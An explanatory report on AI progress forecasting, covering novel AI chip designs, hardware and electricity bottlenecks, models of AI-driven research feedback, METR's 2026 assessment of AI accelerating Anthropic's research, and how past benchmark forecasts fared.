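At the illustrative growth of 15x a year in effective compute, a 3.3x gain is a little over five months of progress. It is about three years of progress in hardware alone, at 1.5x a year. Both figures assume the new device costs no more than the old one. A chip that is 3.3x as fast and 3.3x as expensive would give a developer with a fixed budget no extra compute.

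The value of f depends on the model and the chip. Asterisk reported in 2023 that even the most efficient models spent 40% of their training time on memory. If the remaining 60% were all matrix arithmetic, a device that did this arithmetic 100 times faster would make training only about 2.5 times faster.

However, developers would also change the rest of the job. They could shorten it with software like FlashAttention. If matrix arithmetic took almost no time, they could also choose models that use more of it and less of everything else, so f would rise. Redesigning and testing models takes time, so this extra gain would probably build up over several generations of models.

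### Wafer-scale chips and models fixed in silicon

The two candidates with working language models both reduce the time spent on memory. To write one token, an ordinary chip has to read every parameter the model uses. For a single user, this sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters in bytes

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB as 16-bit numbers. A chip has to read all of them from memory to generate each token for a single user. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.3 TB/s, so it can generate at most about 200 tokens a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic is.

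Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips. The American company Cerebras makes one chip from nearly a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 has 57 times the area of an H100, with 900,000 processing cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2024). SemiAnalysis explains that this type of memory, SRAM, is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space, so ordinary chips have little of it.

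Cerebras claimed 1,800 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B and 450 on Llama 3.1 70B. Willison got 1,833 tokens a second from the company's public demonstration. AI Central's *Hardwired*, written in 2026, gives about 1,900 for the smaller model. Developers can load any model that fits, and use the chip to train models as well as run them.

Few large models fit on one wafer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least four wafers to keep all its parameters on the chips. A trillion-parameter model would need 46 wafers, or 12 at 4 bits per parameter. The links between wafers then limit speed much as the links between ordinary chips do.

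The Toronto start-up Taalas makes chips that can each run only one model. Its HC1 has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B built into the circuit. The company's chief executive says that a single transistor can store four bits and multiply by them, so the chip doesn't need to fetch parameters from separate memory. Taalas reports that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user at roughly 200 watts.

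AI Central puts the Taalas chip at 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 and notes that nobody had published independent tests. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts it at 48 times the speed of Nvidia's chips, so the advantage depends heavily on the baseline. According to Willison (2026), Taalas also rounded the model's parameters to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which the company calls "aggressively quantized". Rounding this heavily can make a model's answers worse.

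Single-user speed also overstates the advantage of both technologies for a busy service. An ordinary chip can read each parameter once and use it for many users' requests, so its total output can be far above 200 tokens a second, and the HC1's 74-fold speedup for one user does not mean that its tokens are 74 times cheaper.

Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* points out that the HC1 is as large as a standard chip can be, yet holds only 8 billion parameters. At the same density, a trillion parameters would take 125 chips. According to Wccftech, Taalas claims 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek's R1 on 30 chips. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so each chip would have to hold about 22 billion, nearly three times as many as the HC1.

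A model fixed in hardware also becomes outdated quickly. Llama 3.1 was 19 months old when Taalas presented the HC1 in February 2026. Taalas can add small adjustments, called LoRA adapters, but any larger change requires a new chip. The company wants to turn a finished model into hardware in two months. Hardwareluxx doubts this, because the final design and verification steps alone normally take several months.

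heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator, and it can't train models at all. It has still attracted a large buyer. In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD announced that it would acquire Taalas, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported.

### Analog, photonic and brain-like devices

Analog in-memory computing would also avoid fetching parameters, but without fixing the model permanently. It stores each parameter as the conductance of a tiny device in a grid, meaning how easily current flows through it. A voltage on each row represents an input. The current through each device is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up:

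I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

Here V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance where row i meets column j, and I_j is the total current in column j. The grid therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step.

One possible device is the memristor, whose resistance depends on the charge that has already passed through it. The smallest laboratory memristors measure about 1 nanometre, according to Asterisk, which calls the technology unproven. The currents are noisy, and converting them to digital numbers and back takes time and energy. Noise is a bigger problem for training than for running a model, because training adds up very small adjustments to each parameter.

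Photonic chips calculate with light. If a beam's brightness represents one number, dimming the beam by a set proportion multiplies that number by another. Asterisk describes an experimental optical switch from IBM that is 1,000 times as fast as a transistor, and one from the University of Arizona that is a million times as fast.

Both results are for single switches, and a processor needs billions. Optical channels must be about as wide as the light's wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres, while transistors have features of tens of nanometres. An optical chip can therefore fit far fewer components into the same area. Component size matters less for carrying data between ordinary chips, so light may be useful there before it is useful for arithmetic.

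Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron sends a brief pulse only when its input passes a threshold, and the parts that receive no pulses use little power. These chips save the most power when most neurons are inactive, so they are poorly suited to the dense matrix arithmetic of a transformer. Thermodynamic devices use the random electrical noise that ordinary circuits suppress. An engineer sets the probabilities of the circuit's different states, and the circuit produces random samples by settling into those states. Both technologies would probably need different kinds of models to show their full advantage.

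Asterisk guessed in 2023 that replacing transistors could make computation 5 to 1,000 times faster, but warned that this might never happen. If matrix arithmetic takes 70% of training time, even a device that does it 1,000 times faster would speed up training by only 3.3x. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues mention neuromorphic and analog computing only when speculating about what a change of paradigm might bring. These devices deserve little weight in forecasts until someone reports their speed and cost for a complete language model, including memory, links and signal conversion.

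### From the laboratory to the data centre

Making one working transistor is much easier than making billions. A team at Tsinghua University claims to have built a transistor 0.34 nanometres long, but a modern chip needs hundreds of billions of them, and factories cannot use every material that laboratories use.

Yield, the share of chips that come out working, gets worse with size. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is

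yield = e^(−AD)

where A is its area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8-square-centimetre chip has a 45% chance of being perfect. A chip as large as the WSE-3 would have about 46 defects on average. Wafer-scale designs therefore need spare cores and a way to route data around the faulty ones.

Software causes further delay because engineers have spent years tuning their programs for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA programming system, and a new kind of chip usually needs much of that work again. Taalas mostly avoids this by building a fixed model into the chip, which means the chip can't adapt to new methods. AI Central reports that only one Taalas engineer works on software, part-time.

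Ordinary chips keep improving while a new device moves from the laboratory to the market. At 36% a year, they become 4.7x faster in five years, so a device that started with a 10x lead and took that long to reach the market would be only about 2x ahead when it arrived. Google's third-generation TPU, a chip designed for machine learning, was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100 despite its larger transistors, but by 2022 Nvidia's H100 led the standard industry benchmark.

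An established company can shorten the last part of this path. Nvidia spent $20 billion on a deal for the technology and staff of Groq, a maker of chips for running models, according to Hashrate Index. It now sells Groq racks to work alongside Rubin, and projects up to 35x more output per megawatt for trillion-parameter models. This is the manufacturer's own projection for a favourable case, but if it is even partly right, Nvidia could bring a specialised chip into wide use much faster than a start-up could, because it already has the customers.

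### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which algorithms researchers develop. In 2020 Sara Hooker described a "hardware lottery", in which a method can win because it suits the available hardware rather than because it is the best idea. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to machine translation, where the hardware lottery produced a sudden break after a decade of steady progress.

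In 2005 Franz Och of Google presented a translation system that improved by about the same amount each time he doubled its training text. Such systems relied on large tables of words and phrases. Researchers tried a neural network for part of the task in 2006, but few adopted the approach for almost a decade.

Meanwhile, chipmakers hit a power limit when shrinking transistors no longer cut their power use proportionally. They turned to chips that do many simple calculations at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) already worked this way, and neural networks suited them well. Once end-to-end neural translation worked, it dominated the annual translation contests within two years. Google Translate switched to it in 2016, and research on the old method soon declined.

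Parallel chips gradually became fast enough for a method that researchers had known for years, so this change did not require a jump in chip speed. A forecaster who extended the trend in translation scores would have missed it, but one who tracked how quickly neural networks improved on GPUs would have had a better chance of seeing it.

The transformer benefits from the same lottery, because its work splits easily across many processors. Methods built on spikes or random sampling have had no comparable hardware, so their weak results on GPUs are little evidence of what they could do on chips of their own. This mismatch also slows the adoption of new chips, since a buyer would have to give up methods that already work. Saphra and colleagues recommend that researchers design algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available. If those algorithms succeeded, that would be an early sign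 that a new chip could matter quickly.

### When cheaper inference raises capability

Running a trained model is called inference. A chip that only does inference can't reduce the cost of pre-training, but it can make reasoning models more capable. If the chip makes tokens cheaper, developers can let a model reason for longer at the same price. Existing models can benefit as soon as the chips are in place, without a new training run.

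Epoch AI estimated that extended thinking gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a gain of roughly 3x. A chip that made tokens 10 to 20 times cheaper could provide the same gain at no extra cost, because the savings would pay for the extra tokens. At a rate of 15x a year, a 3x gain equals about five months of progress. The gain would be smaller for models that already think at length and for tasks where reasoning helps little.

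Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price users pay to reach a fixed benchmark score. One found that it falls 5x to 10x a year, and the other found 13x. A one-off tenfold price cut from new hardware would equal roughly a year of the existing trend, although the trend also reflects better algorithms and competition between sellers.

Faster inference can also speed up training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each problem before the training program adjusts its parameters. Because the later stages are now such a large part of training, faster token generation would save a lot of time. A wafer-scale chip can load the new parameters after each adjustment. Taalas's design allows changes only through small adapters, so it would help much less.

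### What could slow hardware down

A 2023 article in Asterisk gave two reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. First, heat can randomly switch a silicon transistor on and off once its gate, the part that controls the current, is shorter than about 4 or 5 nanometres. Second, factories print circuits with light, which can't produce features much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the semiconductor industry's planning body, expected printing to reach its limit around 2029.

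Such a limit would matter less than it might seem, because manufacturing advances contributed only 3x of Dally's 5,000x, or about 10% a year. Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, yet leading AI chips still became 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. Asterisk estimates that stacking transistors in layers could increase density another 10x by 2030. The larger risk is that transistors stop shrinking at about the same time as the gains from matrix units and shorter numbers run out.

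Component shortages have already limited the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. After the manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main constraint. All three major HBM suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027.

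Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. Producing more of it quickly is hard, because the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in these chips uses three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). Advanced processors may be the next bottleneck. The four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers, though this gets harder as their share grows.

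Electricity could be a tighter limit. Rahman finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that efficiency doubles about every two years. If training compute keeps growing 4x a year, power use has to grow about 2.9x a year despite these gains. At that rate, a 100-megawatt training run would become a 2.3-gigawatt run in three years, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a run across several sites or train for longer, but neither increases the electricity supply.

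The next table compares these risks using the earlier example, in which training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. It assumes algorithms keep improving at that rate, which is optimistic if some of their gains depend on growing compute.

| Illustrative event | Yearly growth of effective compute | Position after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stop improving per dollar | 10x | 0.6 years behind |
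| A shortage halves the growth of training compute for 2 years | 7.5x, then 15x | 0.5 years behind |
| Electricity for training stops growing | 4.2x | 1.9 years behind |

If chips stopped improving completely, language model progress would be delayed by less than eight months over four years, as long as developers could keep buying more chips. A lasting limit on electricity would cause about three times that delay, because it would restrict how many chips they could run. Forecasters are also more likely to foresee supply limits than a new device. Memory factories and power stations take years to build, so much of the capacity that will be available in two years is already under construction or on order.

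## Evidence from inside AI companies: is AI speeding up its own development?

A company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. If the model helps researchers find better methods, the next model arrives sooner or is more capable, and can then help more. This feedback could speed up algorithmic progress without new hardware. Outsiders had little direct evidence of it until November 2026. By then, METR had studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

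### How the feedback could speed up or fade

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the strength of the feedback with a number called r. Cumulative research effort is all the research that anyone has done on a problem so far. Each time it doubles, software efficiency, meaning the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, doubles r times:

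A = R^r

Software efficiency (A) and cumulative research effort (R) are both set to 1 at the start. Doubling R makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one. R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of A, so every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Dividing the extra research by the extra speed gives the change in time:

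time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially. Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | All five doublings (32x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71x as long | 1.5 months | 17 months |
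| 1.2 | 0.89x | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35x | 20 months | 59 months |

Taken literally, the first row implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. Real progress would hit some limit before that, and r would probably fall as researchers used up the easier ideas. In the last row, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate declines.

History gives only a rough idea of r, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. If cumulative research effort has grown 2.5x a year (an assumption for illustration), it has doubled about 1.3 times a year. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year is about 1.6 doublings, so r is about 1.6/1.3, or 1.2. Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year gives an r of 2.5, and Byrnes's 1.3x gives 0.3.

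Assuming fixed hardware lowers the estimate of r further. Forethought calculates that efficiency would have grown only 1.9x a year at constant compute, which implies an r of about 0.7, so the feedback would fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers might have found other methods if their compute had not been growing, so 0.7 may be too low. Nobody can estimate r well enough to be confident whether it is above or below 1.

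### What partial automation does

No company has automated all its research, and AI that only assists people has a different effect. If cumulative effort still grows 2.5x a year and AI doubles the speed of research once, with no further improvement, algorithmic progress is about 1.5 times as fast as usual in the first year and 1.15 times as fast in the second, before settling back to its old rate. The company eventually has done twice as much research as it otherwise would have, which gives it r extra doublings of efficiency.

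A fixed amount of help from AI produces a jump, but the help must keep growing to produce a lasting change of slope. So if a company's algorithms improve at double speed for a whole year, the company must have had much more than a one-off doubling of its research effort, or some other source of progress.

### Why experiments might hold the feedback back

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million AI researchers who share the same chips could produce far more proposals than they could ever try out, and most of them would be waiting for results. Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula for two inputs that only partly replace each other:

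research speed = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour and K is the compute available for experiments, each measured relative to today. The constant ρ measures how easily one can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, research speed can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), even with unlimited labour. That ceiling is 2x when ρ is −1, 5.7x when it is −0.4 and 32x when it is −0.2, and it rises without limit as ρ approaches zero.

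Forethought replies that the usual values of ρ come from ordinary industries, where the balance of workers and machines changed only modestly, and may be a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold increase in research labour. More capable researchers could also choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, and more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought adds that algorithmic progress did not slow down as the largest training runs grew, even though companies could not run many more experiments at full scale.

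For at least some discoveries, small tests are not useful enough to support this reply. Chinchilla's recipe, for example, showed its advantage only at larger scale. The objection is strongest against an explosion of progress on fixed hardware. It is much weaker against a doubling, because even a ceiling of 5.7x is well above 2x, and Anthropic's hardware has not stayed fixed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

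METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence.

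The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which puts the company about 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

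Most of the comparison period falls after the acceleration of 2024, so this would be a second acceleration, in addition to the one in Epoch's data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates of it range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, other factors must explain it. As an illustration, if effective compute normally grows 15x a year (5x from training compute and 3x from better algorithms), progress 1.9 times as fast would require growth of 15^1.9, or about 172x a year. With training compute still growing 5x, algorithms would have to improve about 34x a year instead of 3x. Even the low figure of 1.3 times as fast would require algorithms to improve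 almost 7x a year.

This calculation assumes that gaining a point on the index always takes the same multiple of effective compute. Anthropic may instead have found ways to gain points with less effective compute, for example by training more on the kinds of tasks the index contains. That would be real progress on those tasks but a poor guide to progress on others.

### How much of it is due to AI

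METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Under the 1.9x estimate, this means Anthropic would be working at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution, and at 1.7 times with AI's contribution alone. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

Whether AI caused the acceleration is harder to check than the acceleration itself, because nobody has tested how much slower Anthropic would have been without AI. METR had to judge from interviews, internal measurements and the lack of a better explanation. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that re-examines METR's graph, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but the company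 redacted that explanation.

METR also lists reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like a larger acceleration. If the typical earlier rate were 20% higher, for instance, the 1.9x estimate would fall to 1.6x.

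Other evidence suggests the estimate could be too low. Some of the growth rates METR examined had risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a model was in practice. Automating more research tasks could also raise the pace above the past year's average.

Epoch's public index gives the acceleration less support because it shows no clear second bend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not find a definite explanation for the difference between the two indices. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and more tasks in which a model acts on its own, while mathematics drives the top end of Epoch's. He thinks Anthropic's mix matters more for a feedback loop, since AI research consists largely of that kind of work.

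The two indices also track different things. Epoch's index follows the best model from any developer, and one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals while the frontier advances at its usual rate. The drop from 1.9x to 1.4x when METR's analysis includes other companies' models is consistent with some of Anthropic's acceleration being catch-up.

### Was Mythos Preview a jump or part of a new slope?

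Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, departs most clearly from the earlier trend. Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller family, was only about one point above it.

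Mythos Preview's score fits either a jump or a steeper slope since October 2025, because both would have produced almost the same score. A jump is a natural reading of those results alone, with Anthropic building one unusually capable model while its other models progressed much as before. The next table assumes an old pace of 15 points a year and shows how far above the old line Anthropic's best model should be under each account. For simplicity, it puts Mythos Preview six months after October 2025.

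| Account | At Mythos Preview | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A jump of 6 points, then the old pace | 6 points | 6 points |
| A jump of 6 points, then 1.63 times the old pace | 6 | 11 |
| A new slope of 29 points a year from October 2025 | 7 | 14 |

Only models from later in 2026 can distinguish between these accounts, and several of the most informative ones are not public. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

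Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report that Anthropic published in August, puts Model 2 only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, and Anthropic saw no leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This at first seemed to support a single jump, but it does not show that progress had slowed, because Mythos 5 was itself very recent. A gain of 1.5 points is about five weeks of progress at the old pace and less than three weeks at 29 points a year.

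When all the unreleased models are included, the scores keep rising further above the old trend line. Zvi says this rules out the explanation that Mythos Preview was the only change. According to Infobae, this is also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, since METR could add newer models to the same analysis.

A jump could still be part of the answer. Dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches METR's graph quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, it is 1.69 times the old one. By this account, the pace was perhaps 1.5x for much of 2026 and has reached 2x only recently. The exact slopes deserve little weight, because Dprkay had an Anthropic model draw the alternative graphs from METR's picture and warns that the error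 bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

Scores for the smaller Opus models alone rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. The two trends cannot both last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be training Opus on outputs from Mythos, in which case part of the Opus trend is temporary, as Opus catches up.

Timing also limits how much of the jump AI could have caused, because Anthropic's researchers had only weaker models to help them build Mythos Preview. Any contribution from Mythos Preview itself could appear only in its successors. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview, reports that the company credited the upward bend to advances by human researchers. People could therefore be mainly responsible for the jump, and AI for much of the later slope.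 The summary also mentions that most benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that few evaluations linked Anthropic's internal results to public ones.

By the autumn, a forecaster who saw only public models had no reliable way to tell whether Anthropic was five months ahead of its old trend or moving away from it at nearly double speed. The public record was compatible with both accounts for about half a year. Anthropic could tell them apart, or at least had several more data points.

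### Code, automation and what employees report

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Output had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. Anthropic cautions that 8x almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

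Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the 8x figure implies for research as a whole. He concluded that, under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, including that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

A simple version shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose coding has a weight of one third, so that research output is code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). With other work unchanged, eight times the code doubles output. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output is 1.6 times as high. If coding has a weight of one fifth and there are no extra lines, output is 1.5 times as high.

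Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, which is a reason for caution, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

The index measures who directs the work, which gives little evidence about speed. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and the other 74% had taken as long as before, research would have gone 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For research speed to have doubled, AI must also have helped a great deal with work that people still led. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI was mainly an assistant, and they expected its independent contributions to grow.

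Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is almost fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on six months of data, which are consistent with almost any curve that far ahead. The last tasks may also be much harder to automate than the first. By the same arithmetic as above, if the final 10% of the work stayed at human speed, it would limit the overall speedup to 10x.

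Employees report far larger productivity gains than any of the benchmarks suggest. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

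In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR's previous research had also found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. The earlier survey supported Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low, while the later polls point towards enormous acceleration, but the method was poor in both cases.

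### Anthropic's estimates and the sceptics

Anthropic's published estimates rose through the second half of 2026. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

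The distinction matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's verdict that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

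In September, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Zvi reports that the document estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5x. METR's doubling, 1.9x, covers progress from all causes, whereas Anthropic was assessing AI's contribution. METR's guess about AI's share puts the part due to AI at roughly 1.7x, which is below two and above Anthropic's minimum. The main change between September and November was in the set of models analysed, and the remaining disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty on either side.

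Ramez Naam made a broader case against acceleration in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read success rates on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI rapidly taking over research. OpenAI's later figures weaken this, since success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, though only to 46%. But much of his argument still holds, because someone has to check the work of an agent that fails more than half of these tasks, and checking takes up time the agent was supposed to save.

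Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and METR's from Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe. But an AI that speeds up research should eventually raise success on research tasks as well as benchmark scores. METR could vouch for the doubling only on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. If choosing the right experiment is a messy task, benchmark progress could be faster than progress on the part of research that matters most for AI speeding up its own development.

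### Whether it can continue

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. The finding covers a period in which Anthropic's compute was growing, so it does not show what would happen on fixed hardware. Hardware, staff and AI assistance all increased at once over the past year, so the acceleration in that period does not show whether r is above or below 1 either.

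Cost could become a limit before compute does. Dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that, by mid-August, the tenth of its researchers who use AI most each used at least $7,500 of it a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. The true cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of that, but five more doublings would bring it to $24,000 a day per researcher, so spending cannot keep doubling at that pace for long unless the models become much cheaper to run. Raising the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning is another source of growth that may be nearly exhausted.

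Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety thresholds.

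## The track record of forecasters

METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace surprised even people who expected fast progress, and they had been surprised before. Since early 2025, most forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low, whether they came from a fitted curve, a survey, a forecasting panel or a detailed scenario. Most revenue forecasts were also too low, but some forecasts about public opinion and practical usefulness were too high.

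### Extrapolating through a general score

A forecaster can extrapolate a benchmark by fitting an S-curve to its past scores and extending the curve. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested a method with an extra step. It begins by predicting a model's general ability, z, from an input x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute:

z = a + bx

It then converts general ability into a score y on a particular benchmark:

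y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + kz)))

The constants a, b, c and k come from past data. The team tried two measures of general ability. One, PC-1, is the single number that best captures how models' scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

Putting the first equation into the second again gives an S-curve in x, so the extra step changes the data behind the forecast but not its shape. The team fitted the straight line only to the few record-setting models, but fitted the S-curve to every model with a score, so weaker models could help show how ability translates into scores.

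The team checked the method on 38 models by fitting it to older ones and predicting newer ones. For record-setting models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when predicting from release date alone, 9.5 when predicting Elo first and 8.2 when predicting PC-1 first. Both two-step versions were more accurate using release date than training compute, perhaps because the date also reflects better algorithms. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

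The team then used release dates and Elo to forecast January 2026 scores on three harder benchmarks. The actual scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems) | 87% | 80.9% | 3 months behind |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 66% | 82% | 6 months ahead |
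| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.13 | 17 months ahead |

The last column is a rough conversion based on when the team expected each benchmark to reach 90%, or 1 for RE-Bench. The first two forecasts assume the best publicly known software for running a model as an agent. With a simple set-up, the team expected only 54% and 55%. The RE-Bench forecast had no version that assumed the best software, which accounts for some of its large error. The 1.13 figure covers only five of the seven problems.

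The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high partly because the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark.

Almost all of the team's data came from models built before reasoning training, and the team warned that this new approach could make its forecasts too slow. The uncertainty ranges were also wrongly skewed toward later dates. The team's best guess for when models would reach expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that level in 2025, near the early end of the range.

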